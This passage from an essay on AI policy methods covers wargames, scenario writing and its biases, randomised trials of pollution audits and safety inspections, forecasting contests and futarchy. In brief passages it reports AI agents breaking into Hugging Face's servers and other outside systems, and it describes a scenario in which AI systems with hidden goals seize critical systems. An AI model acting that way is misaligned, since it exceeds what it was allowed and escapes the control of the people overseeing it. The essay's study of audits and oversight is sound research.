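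The format also guarantees a long list of gaps. RAND designed the exercises to find out what capabilities and plans players would want, and people facing an imaginary catastrophe will want nearly everything. Note-takers recorded what players asked for and what their discussion implied they would need, and RAND's analysts then picked out the main issues. A problem that players raised in all four runs, as they did with attribution, is probably not just one person's concern. But players could be expected to raise attribution, because the scenario withheld the attacker's identity.

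The results also depend on who is invited. For Robot Insurgency, RAND looked for people whose offices dealt with AI or national security, then added others who had shown an interest or whom earlier invitees recommended. These are sensible people to ask about a crisis, but they may take rogue AI more seriously than a real president or cabinet, who might not believe the briefing at first. They also lose nothing by recommending an unpopular policy.

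Facilitators have even more influence in open-ended games, where they must judge on the spot whether a clever plan works. Another participant in the AI Futures Project's exercise, who compared it with a shorter game, wished that rulings in both depended less on the facilitators' quick calls. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) tests this influence directly, with AI models as the judges. Its exercise concerns a real incident from July 2026, when AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The players' 378 moves follow a fixed script, so the researchers can change the judge or the method of judging and count how many rulings change. Without the script, one different ruling would lead players to make different moves, and a few turns later nobody could tell what had caused the new outcome.

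The same problem makes it hard to learn from these games whether an institution works. Suppose one group has a hotline to Beijing and avoids a war, while another has no hotline and ends up in one. The hotline may have helped, or the second group may have had a more aggressive defence secretary. Smith and colleagues planned to rerun Robot Insurgency with additions, such as a way to trace the attack quickly, to see whether they helped. That would be an improvement, especially if they assigned the additions to groups at random. In the original four runs, the team was still adjusting the scenario as it went.

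A convincing test would take many games. If an institution raised the share of good endings from 40% to 60%, a very large effect, researchers would need roughly 95 games with it and 95 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a dozen players per game, that is about 2,300 people. RAND's first 52 exercises averaged fewer than six exercises per scenario. Hundreds of exercises would be enough, but only if they all used the same scenario and randomly varied one thing.

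Deterrence researchers have begun to run games designed as experiments, with large numbers of human players, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and foreign policy. In one, Tantalus, players choose an action before they receive any threats from the others, which helps researchers see whether a threat changed someone's mind. In a similar game about AI, a player representing a company could choose how much to spend on safety, then learn that an inspector is coming.

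Crisis games are cheaper to run with AI models in place of human players. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had three models play 21 nuclear crises against each other and varied the circumstances, with a hard deadline in some and fear of a first strike in others. Researchers can repeat such games as often as they like, but because the results only describe how the models behave, they don't show what a frightened official would do.

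Exercises may also help by changing the people who play them. Adler says his game changed how he thinks about AI risk, and an official who has had to respond to an attack in a game without knowing who was behind it may be quicker to fund a way to find out. But Adler had worked on AI safety for years, and people can find an experience vivid without learning anything true from it. Researchers could test whether players learn by questioning them before and after a game, along with a similar group who only read the briefing, and checking whether the players became better at judging risks or only more worried.

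## Whether scenarios mislead their writers and readers

A detailed scenario will almost certainly not happen as written. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of them all happening is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Readers and writers who find every step believable can easily miss this.

The same arithmetic applies to anything that has to keep working. According to Friedman, the analysis behind "AI 2040: Plan A" gives the plan's treaty roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. A risk of just over 6% a year is enough to produce that figure.

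A policy can still work if the story about it doesn't come true, because there may be several ways past each step. Suppose the story has ten steps, and at each one the first route works 80% of the time and, when it fails, a fallback works 80% of the time. The exact story, in which the first route always works, has an 11% chance of coming true. With the fallbacks, each step succeeds 96% of the time, and the chance of getting past all ten is 66%. But if both routes depend on a president who takes the danger seriously, they will probably fail together.

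Leaving out everything strange doesn't make a scenario realistic. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* points out that a future without any unlikely events is itself very unlikely. If twenty possible surprises each have an independent 10% chance of happening, the chance that none of them happens is only about 12%.

Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy needs. The objection applies when the scenario is used to decide whether to spend years campaigning for inspections of data centres, because that decision depends on how likely two governments are to allow them. But a scenario can assume the governments' consent if it only tests whether inspectors could find a secret data centre.

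### Why added detail makes a story more convincing

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more likely, since every future that fits the longer version also fits the shorter one. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often judge the longer version more likely. They told 115 students about Mr F., picked at random from a health survey of men in British Columbia, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second answer can't be right, but 58% chose it. When the detail about age concerned a different man, only 29% made the mistake. Much of the error came from the link between age and heart attacks.

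They found the same thing with forecasts. In 1982 they asked people to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. One group saw only the event, and another saw the event with a possible cause.

| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate with a cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1% (an earthquake in California causes it) |
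| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations | 0.14% | 0.47% (and Russia invades Poland) |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | 0.36% (and oil prices rise dramatically) |

The participants were 245 students and 115 forecasters. Most of the forecasters were professional analysts attending a congress in Istanbul, and many had used scenarios in their work, so experience didn't protect them.

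It is less clear which group was nearer the truth. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, and those who read about Poland may have learnt of a danger that the others hadn't thought of. That can't explain the answers about Mr F., because those students saw both options side by side. But such errors are much rarer when people estimate how many of 100 men fit each description, and some psychologists think many people misunderstand the question rather than the probabilities. Scenario writers could likewise ask readers in how many of 100 possible futures a treaty survives.

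Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is possible, but they warn against using scenarios to judge its probability, especially when the scenario describes a plan. It is easy to picture a plan succeeding through a chain of likely steps, but it can also fail in many individually unlikely ways, and nobody pictures them all. A treaty on AI might fail because of an election, a stolen model, a war over Taiwan or an inspector's mistake, and a scenario's author could reasonably leave out any one of these.

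### Imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

People can be misled in this way even without a detailed story. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes two experiments. In the first, run before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better record of wins and losses. Some students in both experiments also had to explain the event, but this made no further difference.

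Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found in 1982 that imagining can also change what people do. Some homeowners in Arizona heard about the advantages of cable television, while others imagined enjoying them. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second. De Brigard (2022), in *Coming to Grips With the Past*, lists this among several studies where people who repeatedly imagined a future event came to think it more likely. According to Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006), just naming an outcome can make it seem more likely, and asking people to imagine or explain it has a stronger effect.

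*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of these experiments, suggests that this happens because people temporarily assume something is true when they imagine or explain it, and check how well it fits what they know. Any task that makes them do this is enough to raise their confidence.

This finding is a concern for scenario scrutiny, which is a task of this kind. The AI Futures Project warns that writers may overestimate the chance of a future they have described in detail. Its writers spent months doing what Carroll's students did briefly, but they also looked for holes in the story, which Carroll didn't ask the students to do.

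### When scenario exercises help

An obvious remedy is to imagine other outcomes as well. The psychologists Hirt and Markman found that explaining any plausible alternative, not only the opposite outcome, made people less biased towards the outcome they had explained first.

But Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' political forecasts for almost twenty years, found that considering many alternatives can do harm. In an exercise Collins describes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, experts estimated the chance that Canada would break up, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. Their first probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. When Tetlock split the question into many smaller scenarios, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of bitterness, the probabilities added up to 158% on average.

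The worst results came from the experts Tetlock calls "foxes", who combine many ideas and usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. The foxes' probabilities added up to 209%, and rescaling them to total 100% still left the foxes no more accurate than the hedgehogs. Rescaling can leave an inflated estimate too high. For example, an expert might first give a break-up of Canada a 20% chance, then imagine many routes to it and give those routes 60% in total, while still giving a united Canada 80%. Rescaling turns the 60% into 43% (60 out of 140), still more than double the original estimate.

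Econlib (2006), discussing the same exercise and a similar one on Japan's economy, reports that thinking through scenarios raised experts' probabilities for events that didn't happen, especially among foxes who specialised in the topic. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use scenarios to open closed minds, because the people who changed their minds were those who least needed to, and the hedgehogs mostly dismissed the odd possibilities.

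Other studies are more favourable. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker, a management scholar, reported that business students who worked with scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which suggests less overconfidence. On this account, scenarios counter overconfidence with another bias, since a vivid story makes a neglected possibility feel more likely. In 2013 Meissner and Wulf found that scenario planning made students' decisions less sensitive to the wording of the choice. Neither result contradicts Tetlock's, because a method that lowers people's confidence helps those who are overconfident but may harm those who aren't.

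*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the best experiment. In the tournament's first year, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 people to no training or to about 45 minutes of either scenario or probability training. The scenario group learnt to generate new futures and consider more possibilities. The probability group learnt to check how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and avoid common mistakes. The outcomes of 85 questions became known during the year, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

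The researchers scored each forecast from 0 for perfect to 2 for completely wrong. A simple average of the scores they list for different groups and periods is 0.36 with no training, 0.34 with scenario training and 0.31 with probability training. Scenario training therefore helped, but less than probability training. The researchers dropped scenario training in the second year.

The scenario training also included a warning not to assign competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Tetlock was one of the researchers, and the warning may explain why this group avoided the problem that experts had in his earlier research. But the questions stayed open for only about three months on average, so the result is only weak evidence about scenarios that run to 2040.

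### Fiction isn't a sample of the future

The experiments so far concern people's judgement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more basic objection in a 2007 essay on generalising from fictional evidence. People discussing AI often start from *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* and argue about whether the future will be like that. But writers invented those events, usually because they made a good story, so they are not even one example of what AI does. The films can also mislead people who don't believe them. Someone who argues that the future won't be like *The Terminator* is still starting from it, and may never consider the many possibilities that no film has shown.

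The same objection applies to careful scenarios. The worldbuilding contest's rules required happy endings, and the two presidents in "AI 2040: Plan A" settle their argument correctly because its writers chose that outcome.

A scenario can still contain good arguments that don't depend on its story. For example, inspectors could track new chips because only a few factories make them. A reader can test a scenario by removing the characters and dates and checking which claims still have support. Plan A's methods for counting chips pass this test much better than its account of how the American government behaves.

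### What an optimistic forecast leaves unclear

Ngo, the critic whom the AI Futures Project paid, calls AI 2040 an optimistic forecast, which he thinks is neither a prediction nor a recommendation. AI 2040 leaves out both futures its writers considered impossible and futures they considered bad, so readers can't tell why a given event is in the story. For example, in the scenario humanity hands over control to AI systems in 2040. That could be the best outcome the writers can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the one that would persuade the most people.

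Another example is the scenario's promise of "five centuries in five years" of progress during a supposed slowdown. Ngo doubts that even people who favour fast AI development want this. Its authors might answer that nothing slower is politically possible. But if well-known advocates of caution publish such a fast plan, a politician who wants to go slower may look extreme. Deciding how optimistic a scenario should be is then a political choice, even when the scenario looks like a forecast.

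Krier, as quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, adds that the level of detail can create a false sense of coherence, and that it is easy to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. He compares the way Plan A piles up disputed assumptions to a highly leveraged bet. The response says that designing such a scenario is very difficult. While writing the plan, its writers often had ideas that seemed good on their own but conflicted with another part of it, so they had to choose between them.

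Both can be right, because a consistent story may still rest on false assumptions. The work described removes contradictions, but it doesn't show that AI will transform the economy in the 2030s. If that transformation doesn't happen, many parts of the scenario will be wrong together, even if they are consistent with each other.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that scenarios can mislead both readers and writers. A scenario has to follow one path, so its writers can't easily say, "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". Readers can't see which events the writers are confident about or which ones the policy depends on, and they may waste time arguing about trivial details. Writers may feel surer of their views while remaining confused about the parts they skipped. The group thinks the biggest risk is focusing too much on one future, since even the best guess may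 not be very likely. Its remedies are to add notes on confidence, invite outside reviewers, write several scenarios and prefer policies that would work in many of them. It published a separate document on Plan A's assumptions but still wishes it had more clearly separated what it wants from what it expects.

It also suggests a useful check for smaller policies. The writer first describes the future they expect without the policy, then adds the policy and sees whether anything changes. If nothing does, they look for a future in which the policy would matter and ask how much of the original story they had to change. A liability law, for example, might matter only if AI causes several moderate disasters before it causes a large one. That could happen, but the law's supporters should say that they are assuming it.

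The group's main defence is that other ways of recommending AI policy are worse. Many policy papers avoid real claims about the future, so nobody can show they were wrong. Astral Codex Ten calls Plan A a "floor" because, when a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a race with China, people can ask where the proposal leads and whether that outcome is at least as good as Plan A's.

This argument works well against vague proposals, but it gives less support to long stories, because a table of assumptions, each with a probability and a note on what happens if the assumption fails, would also be specific. Readers would be much less likely to mistake the table for a description of the future, though far fewer people would read it.

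### Whether stories of a race help to cause one

Some critics worry that scenarios can help bring about the events they describe. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, warned that talk of an "AI race" could encourage developers and countries to cut corners on safety and treat each other as enemies, even before any real race had begun. They wanted researchers to describe AI development in ways that made cooperation seem natural.

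The simple game by Askell and colleagues shows how this could work. With the payoffs used earlier, a company takes care only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If a widely read story lowers the company's estimate from 70% to 60%, the company stops taking care, even though its rival has not changed its behavior. The rival may then read about this and stop taking care too.

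Ngo argues that AI 2040 makes racing look normal and trust look naive, because neither country in the scenario trusts the other and their whole treaty centres on checking for cheating. He compares this to the mathematician John von Neumann's support for a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Ngo thinks von Neumann reasoned about what rivals must do in theory and ignored the many practical things that held the United States and the Soviet Union back. He thinks intellectuals make this mistake more easily than ordinary citizens.

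AI 2027 had millions of readers, enough to make a difference, but a frightening story can push people either way. It might persuade one official to race harder and another to seek a deal, the response AI 2027 was meant to encourage. Companies would compete for money, chips and customers even without such stories, so it is hard to tell how much the stories add to the competition.

Planning for distrust can also reduce it, because a government that can count its rival's chips doesn't have to assume the worst. An experiment could settle part of the dispute. Researchers could give officials the same facts about American and Chinese AI, presenting the situation to half of them as a race and to the other half as a shared danger, and then ask which policies they would support.

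### How AI 2027's forecasts have fared

AI 2027 makes many dated predictions, and early in 2026 its authors graded the ones for 2025. They found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. Kokotajlo says that AI companies' revenue has since grown faster, and AI has added more to economic growth, than the scenario predicted.

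One reader argues that AI has turned out better aligned than AI 2027 suggested and has done hardly any harm. The OpenAI agents that attacked unrelated computer systems in 2026 are evidence against that. It is also too early to judge the scenario's most important prediction, because Agent-4, the system that OpenBrain's staff can't trust, doesn't appear until the second half of 2027.

The political forecasts have been less accurate. In the scenario, the Chinese government begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and gathers the country's best researchers around one company, but in December 2026 Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were still releasing their own models. The scenario also contains nothing like the White House accord of September 2026, or the head of a leading developer asking the government to slow down the whole industry.

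Krier says that people who praise the authors' record score its political predictions very selectively. The authors' reply to him defends their method but doesn't address this criticism. Kokotajlo does admit to one political mistake in his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which exaggerated AI's ability to persuade people. He says the scenario also underestimated AI's contribution to economic growth, as AI 2027 did.

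A handful of predictions chosen by the authors and their critics isn't a proper test. But it would make sense for the technical forecasts to be better than the political ones, since the authors could extend trends in computing power and test scores, whereas a few leaders can change a country's policy in a week. This is a problem for Plan A because, although its technical parts build on the group's stronger subject, the plan starts only if an American president proposes a deal and China accepts.

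Scoring a scenario fairly is also difficult because its events don't come with probabilities. An author may privately give an event a 38% chance but write that it happens. If it doesn't, the private forecast scores a respectable 0.29 under the rule from Mellers's tournament, while a grader who treats the sentence in the story as a certain prediction would score it 2, the worst possible. Authors could avoid this by publishing probabilities with the story and letting outsiders choose which ones to grade.

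### Several futures at once

Publishing several scenarios is another way to avoid fixing on one future. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five, which officials can use to test their plans.

| Scenario | AI by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress has slowed | The economy gains little, few people lose their jobs, and safeguards contain most harms |
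| Open Frontier | Progress has slowed | Many companies and countries compete, and widely available models bring widespread misuse |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work | People stay involved in most tasks, allies share safety standards, and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | AI can do most remote work | Many office workers lose their jobs, and most of the profits go abroad |
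| Take-Off | AI beats experts at virtually every intellectual task | An arms race pushes safety aside, and AI systems with hidden goals gain control of critical systems |

An official could use these scenarios to examine, for example, a plan to place outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies. The plan might work well in Augmented Growth. In Open Frontier, the evaluators would miss much of the danger because criminals could run capable models themselves. In Take-Off, the plan would have to be working before 2029, when the most dangerous systems arrive. An official who used a single scenario would probably find only one of these problems.

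The office built its first set of scenarios in 2023 from five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate. Taking two extremes for each gave 32 combinations. The team removed those that made no sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The new set adds a sixth uncertainty, about jobs, which would double the combinations to 64.

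Combining uncertainties quickly produces too many scenarios to manage. Katzke (2024), in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, describes one study whose 14 uncertainties could produce more than 15 million scenarios. Studying each uncertainty separately avoids this problem but can give the wrong answer. For instance, people might prefer AGI to arrive in twenty years rather than five, but not if alignment turns out to be easy and AGI would do a lot of good.

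Scenario writers therefore have to choose which futures to include, and their choice can tilt the result. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started with nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations. Its report *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The team left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. It wanted a manageable number of scenarios and thought the dangerous versions mattered more for policy, though it didn't consider the omitted futures unlikely. A minister using these scenarios to decide whether to restrict such models would therefore see the case for restricting them more clearly than the case against.

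The British scenarios leave out any response by the UK government so that officials can add their own. This makes them useful for testing a policy but not for judging whether a government would adopt it in time, which is the hardest question for Wagner's story and for Plan A.

It gives no probabilities either. A safety rule that cost £1 billion in every scenario and prevented £20 billion of damage in Take-Off, but none in the other four, would be worthwhile if Take-Off had more than a 5% chance. Readers who see five scenarios side by side may assume that each has a 20% chance and adopt the rule, though the set gives them no reason to prefer 20% to 2% or 50%. In Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), the foresight researcher Peter Scoblic criticises scenario planners who treat the future as though nobody could know anything about it.

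Katzke proposes using scenarios to find the right questions and then asking forecasters to answer them. In this example, the important question is how likely Take-Off is, and forecasters could start with earlier signs of it, such as how much of their own research AI companies will automate next year. Katzke admits that forecasters have often done poorly on AI, partly because there are few similar events to compare it with. A rough estimate would still be better than an accidental 20%. Officials should also write down their own estimates before reading the stories, so that they can see afterwards how much their estimates changed and ask whether they learnt anything that justified the change.

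## Randomised trials of audits, inspections and decision methods

Comparing companies that were inspected with companies that weren't doesn't reliably show whether inspections work. Inspectors often go where there has been an accident or a complaint, so the companies they visit are more dangerous to begin with, which can make inspections look harmful. Comparing a company's injuries before and after an inspection can also mislead. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) explained to a committee of the US Congress that injuries usually fall after a sudden rise anyway, so an inspection that follows a bad year can look helpful even if it did nothing.

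Random assignment avoids both problems. If a lottery decides which companies get an inspection, the inspected and uninspected companies differ beforehand only by chance, and in a large sample those differences mostly even out. There are too few leading AI developers to split into two groups and compare, so the best trials of audits and inspections come from textile mills in India and hazardous workplaces in the United States.

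### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. For many of them, a private auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. A factory could keep the same auditor for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories chose and paid their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile mill cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

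Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for a random half of 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

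Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where an auditor would put them to please a client without looking suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest about the factories in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest people.

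About six months after the last audit, average factory pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run policy trials, reports a 28% reduction. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator penalised extreme violations far more often than small ones. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its power over 70% of the time when the factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when it was less than 50% over.

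The fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in auditors' honesty, because the average depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories that stayed under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues cap the highest readings, the reduction shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They also introduced the reforms as a package, so the trial can't show which part mattered most. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution once their pay depended on accuracy, but every auditor in the new system got this incentive at the same time, so the evidence for its effect is weaker. The trial also lasted only two years, which may have been too short for auditors and the people checking them to start colluding.

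Even so, the regulator was convinced, and according to J-PAL, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, using software that prevents officials and auditors from influencing the assignments.

### More inspections and better-aimed ones

The same researchers ran another experiment alongside the audit trial, with much weaker results. They doubled how often the regulator's own inspectors visited some factories, assigning the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

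The extra visits were assigned at random, so they found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves. When inspectors chose, they might visit the factories they expected to pollute most ten times a year, while half of all factories got less than one visit a year. Using a model fitted to the trial's data, Duflo and colleagues estimate that the visits inspectors chose reduced pollution three times as much as random ones. Inspectors had poor information about pollution and could have chosen better with more.

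Assigning auditors at random helped by stopping factories from choosing their own, but sending inspectors to randomly chosen factories did little when the inspectors had no reason to suspect them.

Inspections seem to have worked better in California, where the workplace safety agency inspected some randomly chosen firms in dangerous industries between 1996 and 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, and the improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers counted insurance claims because inspectors often make firms keep fuller accident logs, which can make injuries seem to have risen.

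The study found no sign that inspections hurt business. But its estimate for sales ranged from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so inspections could have reduced sales by an amount the study was too small to detect.

The inspections were random, but this was not quite a randomised trial. According to a review by the US Department of Labor, the researchers didn't know which firms had been in the draw for inspection, so they had to find comparable firms themselves. The department rated the evidence as "moderate".

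A larger federal programme provides a better test because it used a lottery, between 2001 and 2010, to choose which of 13,251 dangerous workplaces to target for inspection. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that the chosen workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. The 3% figure also understates the effect of an inspection, because a fifth of the chosen workplaces never had one and about a quarter of the others had one later. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection prevented 9% of the workplace's serious injuries over the next five years. They calculate that the agency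 could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

One plausible reason random inspections helped in America but hardly at all in Gujarat is that employers pay for much of the harm when workers get hurt. Levine estimates that an inspection in California saved employers and their insurers about $98,000 to $197,000 over five years, so an inspector who points out a dangerous machine may benefit the firm. A factory that cleans its waste water pays for the cleaning, while the benefit goes to people downstream.

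An AI developer is like the employer when a fault annoys its customers. But the worst dangers of advanced AI are mostly to strangers, and there the developer is like the polluter, so inspections without penalties would probably achieve little.

Targeting also works differently in AI. With so few leading developers, inspectors could visit all of them, and the hard choice would be where to look inside each one. Purely random checks would often land on routine work. But if inspectors looked only where the developer told them to, they would miss whatever it wanted to hide. It would make sense to aim most checks at the riskiest work and keep some random, so that developers can't predict every check.

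### Whether the Gujarat reforms would work for AI auditors

The Gujarat reforms changed who chose and paid the auditors and who checked their work. They also relied on a regulator that was already willing to punish the worst offenders. Audits of AI developers currently fall short in all these respects.

Most outside assessors of AI use only public information and products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers that allow deeper access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published. This is close to the old system in Gujarat. Even an auditor who takes no money from a developer needs the developer's permission to come back, and could lose access after a harsh report. A legal right of access would solve that problem, which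 a central fund would not.

Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that assess AI systems, want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to be hired on standard terms. They also want a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The Gujarat trial suggests that changing how auditors are paid should come first. Disclosure would have changed little there, because everybody already knew that factories paid their auditors, and even the auditors agreed that the reports were unreliable.

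Random assignment would be harder in AI because few organisations can examine a leading AI model, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to choose from. An auditor also needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in similar fields, such as financial auditing. For example, a developer could get a randomly chosen auditor for three years and have no power to dismiss it. The auditor would then have much less reason to please the developer.

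Checking the auditors is also harder in AI. The engineering colleges could repeat a pollution reading because it was a number and the same chimney was still there ten days later. Some claims about AI can also be rechecked, since a second auditor can rerun a safety test or count how many training runs a developer's monitoring covers. But Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its systems, so developers would have to keep a copy of exactly what the auditor examined. If an auditor concludes that a model has no hidden goals, the checker has no reading to repeat and can only judge whether the auditor worked carefully.

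Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much confidence they justify. Only at the top level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the developer, and nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. They recommend level 1, the best of current practice, for frontier AI in general for now, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

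Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical proposal to check auditors by secretly changing something and seeing whether they report it. This is difficult to do with a factory's pollution but may suit AI better, because a regulator could hide known faults in copies of a model and count how many the auditors find.

This would also get around the shortage of developers, because the trial would compare teams of auditors instead of companies. The developer could pay half the teams, chosen at random, and a central fund could pay the rest. If false all-clears fell as much as false reports did in Gujarat, from 29% to 5%, about 40 audits in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

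Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits before they buy AI systems, so a developer that refused one could lose contracts. That penalty might be enough for minor faults. But suppose a developer expects to gain $1 billion by releasing a model before its rivals, and a bad audit has a 50% chance of costing it a $100 million contract. The expected loss is only $50 million, so the developer releases the model. To prevent irreversible harm, a regulator would need the power to block a release because of a bad audit, since a fine would come too late.

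The reform in Gujarat made the worst polluters cleaner but left most others as they were. This is disappointing if the aim is for everyone to obey the law, but a similar effect on AI developers could prevent most of the harm, because a single reckless developer could cause a catastrophe.

### Forecasting contests and AI forecasters

Good audits give a government better facts, but it still has to predict the effects of its policies. Reformers hope prediction markets or forecasting tournaments can help, and researchers have compared these methods in a large randomised experiment.

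Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 events, such as elections and conflicts. They randomly assigned some people to trade in a prediction market and others to state their probabilities directly, either alone or in teams. The market was more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But the teams' forecasts were more accurate than the market's once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the averages for systematic errors. A government can therefore use a crowd's forecasts without setting up a market.

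Governments may also soon not need a large group of human forecasters. In September 2026, according to AFP, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that no AI had won before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a separate comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points in spring 2025.

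A ministry could now get a thousand forecasts from AI models in a day at little cost. However, as with Mellers's tournament, success on short-term questions is only modest evidence that a forecaster can predict what a treaty will do over ten years. A ministry that asks a developer's model how a law would affect that developer also faces a conflict of interest much like the one Gujarat's regulator faced with the factories' auditors. It could use models from several developers and track their accuracy, though they might all share a bias on whether to regulate AI.

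None of these contests tested whether officials who receive better forecasts make better decisions. A government could test this by giving forecasts to a random half of the teams working on similar problems, then comparing how the two halves' projects turn out.

### Why a conditional forecast can mislead

Futarchy requires more than accurate forecasts, because it treats the difference between traders' forecasts with and without a law as the law's effect. The blogger dynomight argues in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that this confuses correlation with causation. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* compares the problem to evidence about vitamin D. People with high levels of it in their blood die less often, but they also tend to be richer and thinner and to smoke less. Randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little.

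The same thing can happen with a law on AI. Suppose that, without any law, AI will cause either ten serious accidents in the next five years or two, and traders consider these equally likely. A proposed inspection law would prevent a quarter of the accidents in either case. Ministers have secret intelligence about which case is true. They have an 80% chance of passing the law in the ten-accident case and a 20% chance in the two-accident case.

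| | If the law passes | If the law fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI is dangerous | 80% | 20% |
| Accidents if AI is dangerous | 7.5 | 10 |
| Accidents if AI is fairly safe | 1.5 | 2 |
| Accidents traders should expect | 6.3 | 3.6 |

Both forecasts in the last row are correct, but the difference between them does not measure the law's effect. The law would prevent 1.5 accidents on average, yet the traders expect 2.7 more accidents if it passes, because ministers are more likely to pass it when they have seen something frightening.

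Defenders of futarchy fairly answer that a small bias in prices doesn't matter if the market still ranks the options correctly, but here it ranks them in the wrong order. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes a society under futarchy that makes the wrong choice for the same reason.

The problem gets smaller if prices alone decide and no minister acts on secret information, as in Wagner's story, but it doesn't disappear, because some traders know more than others. Suppose a law will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100 points, with equal chances, and an ordinary trader expects experts to work out which before the market closes. If the answer is 0, the law will fail and the trader will get a refund, so the trader can pay almost 100 for a contract on a law worth 50 on average. If the experts never work it out and the price stays too high, the risky law could beat a safe one worth 60.

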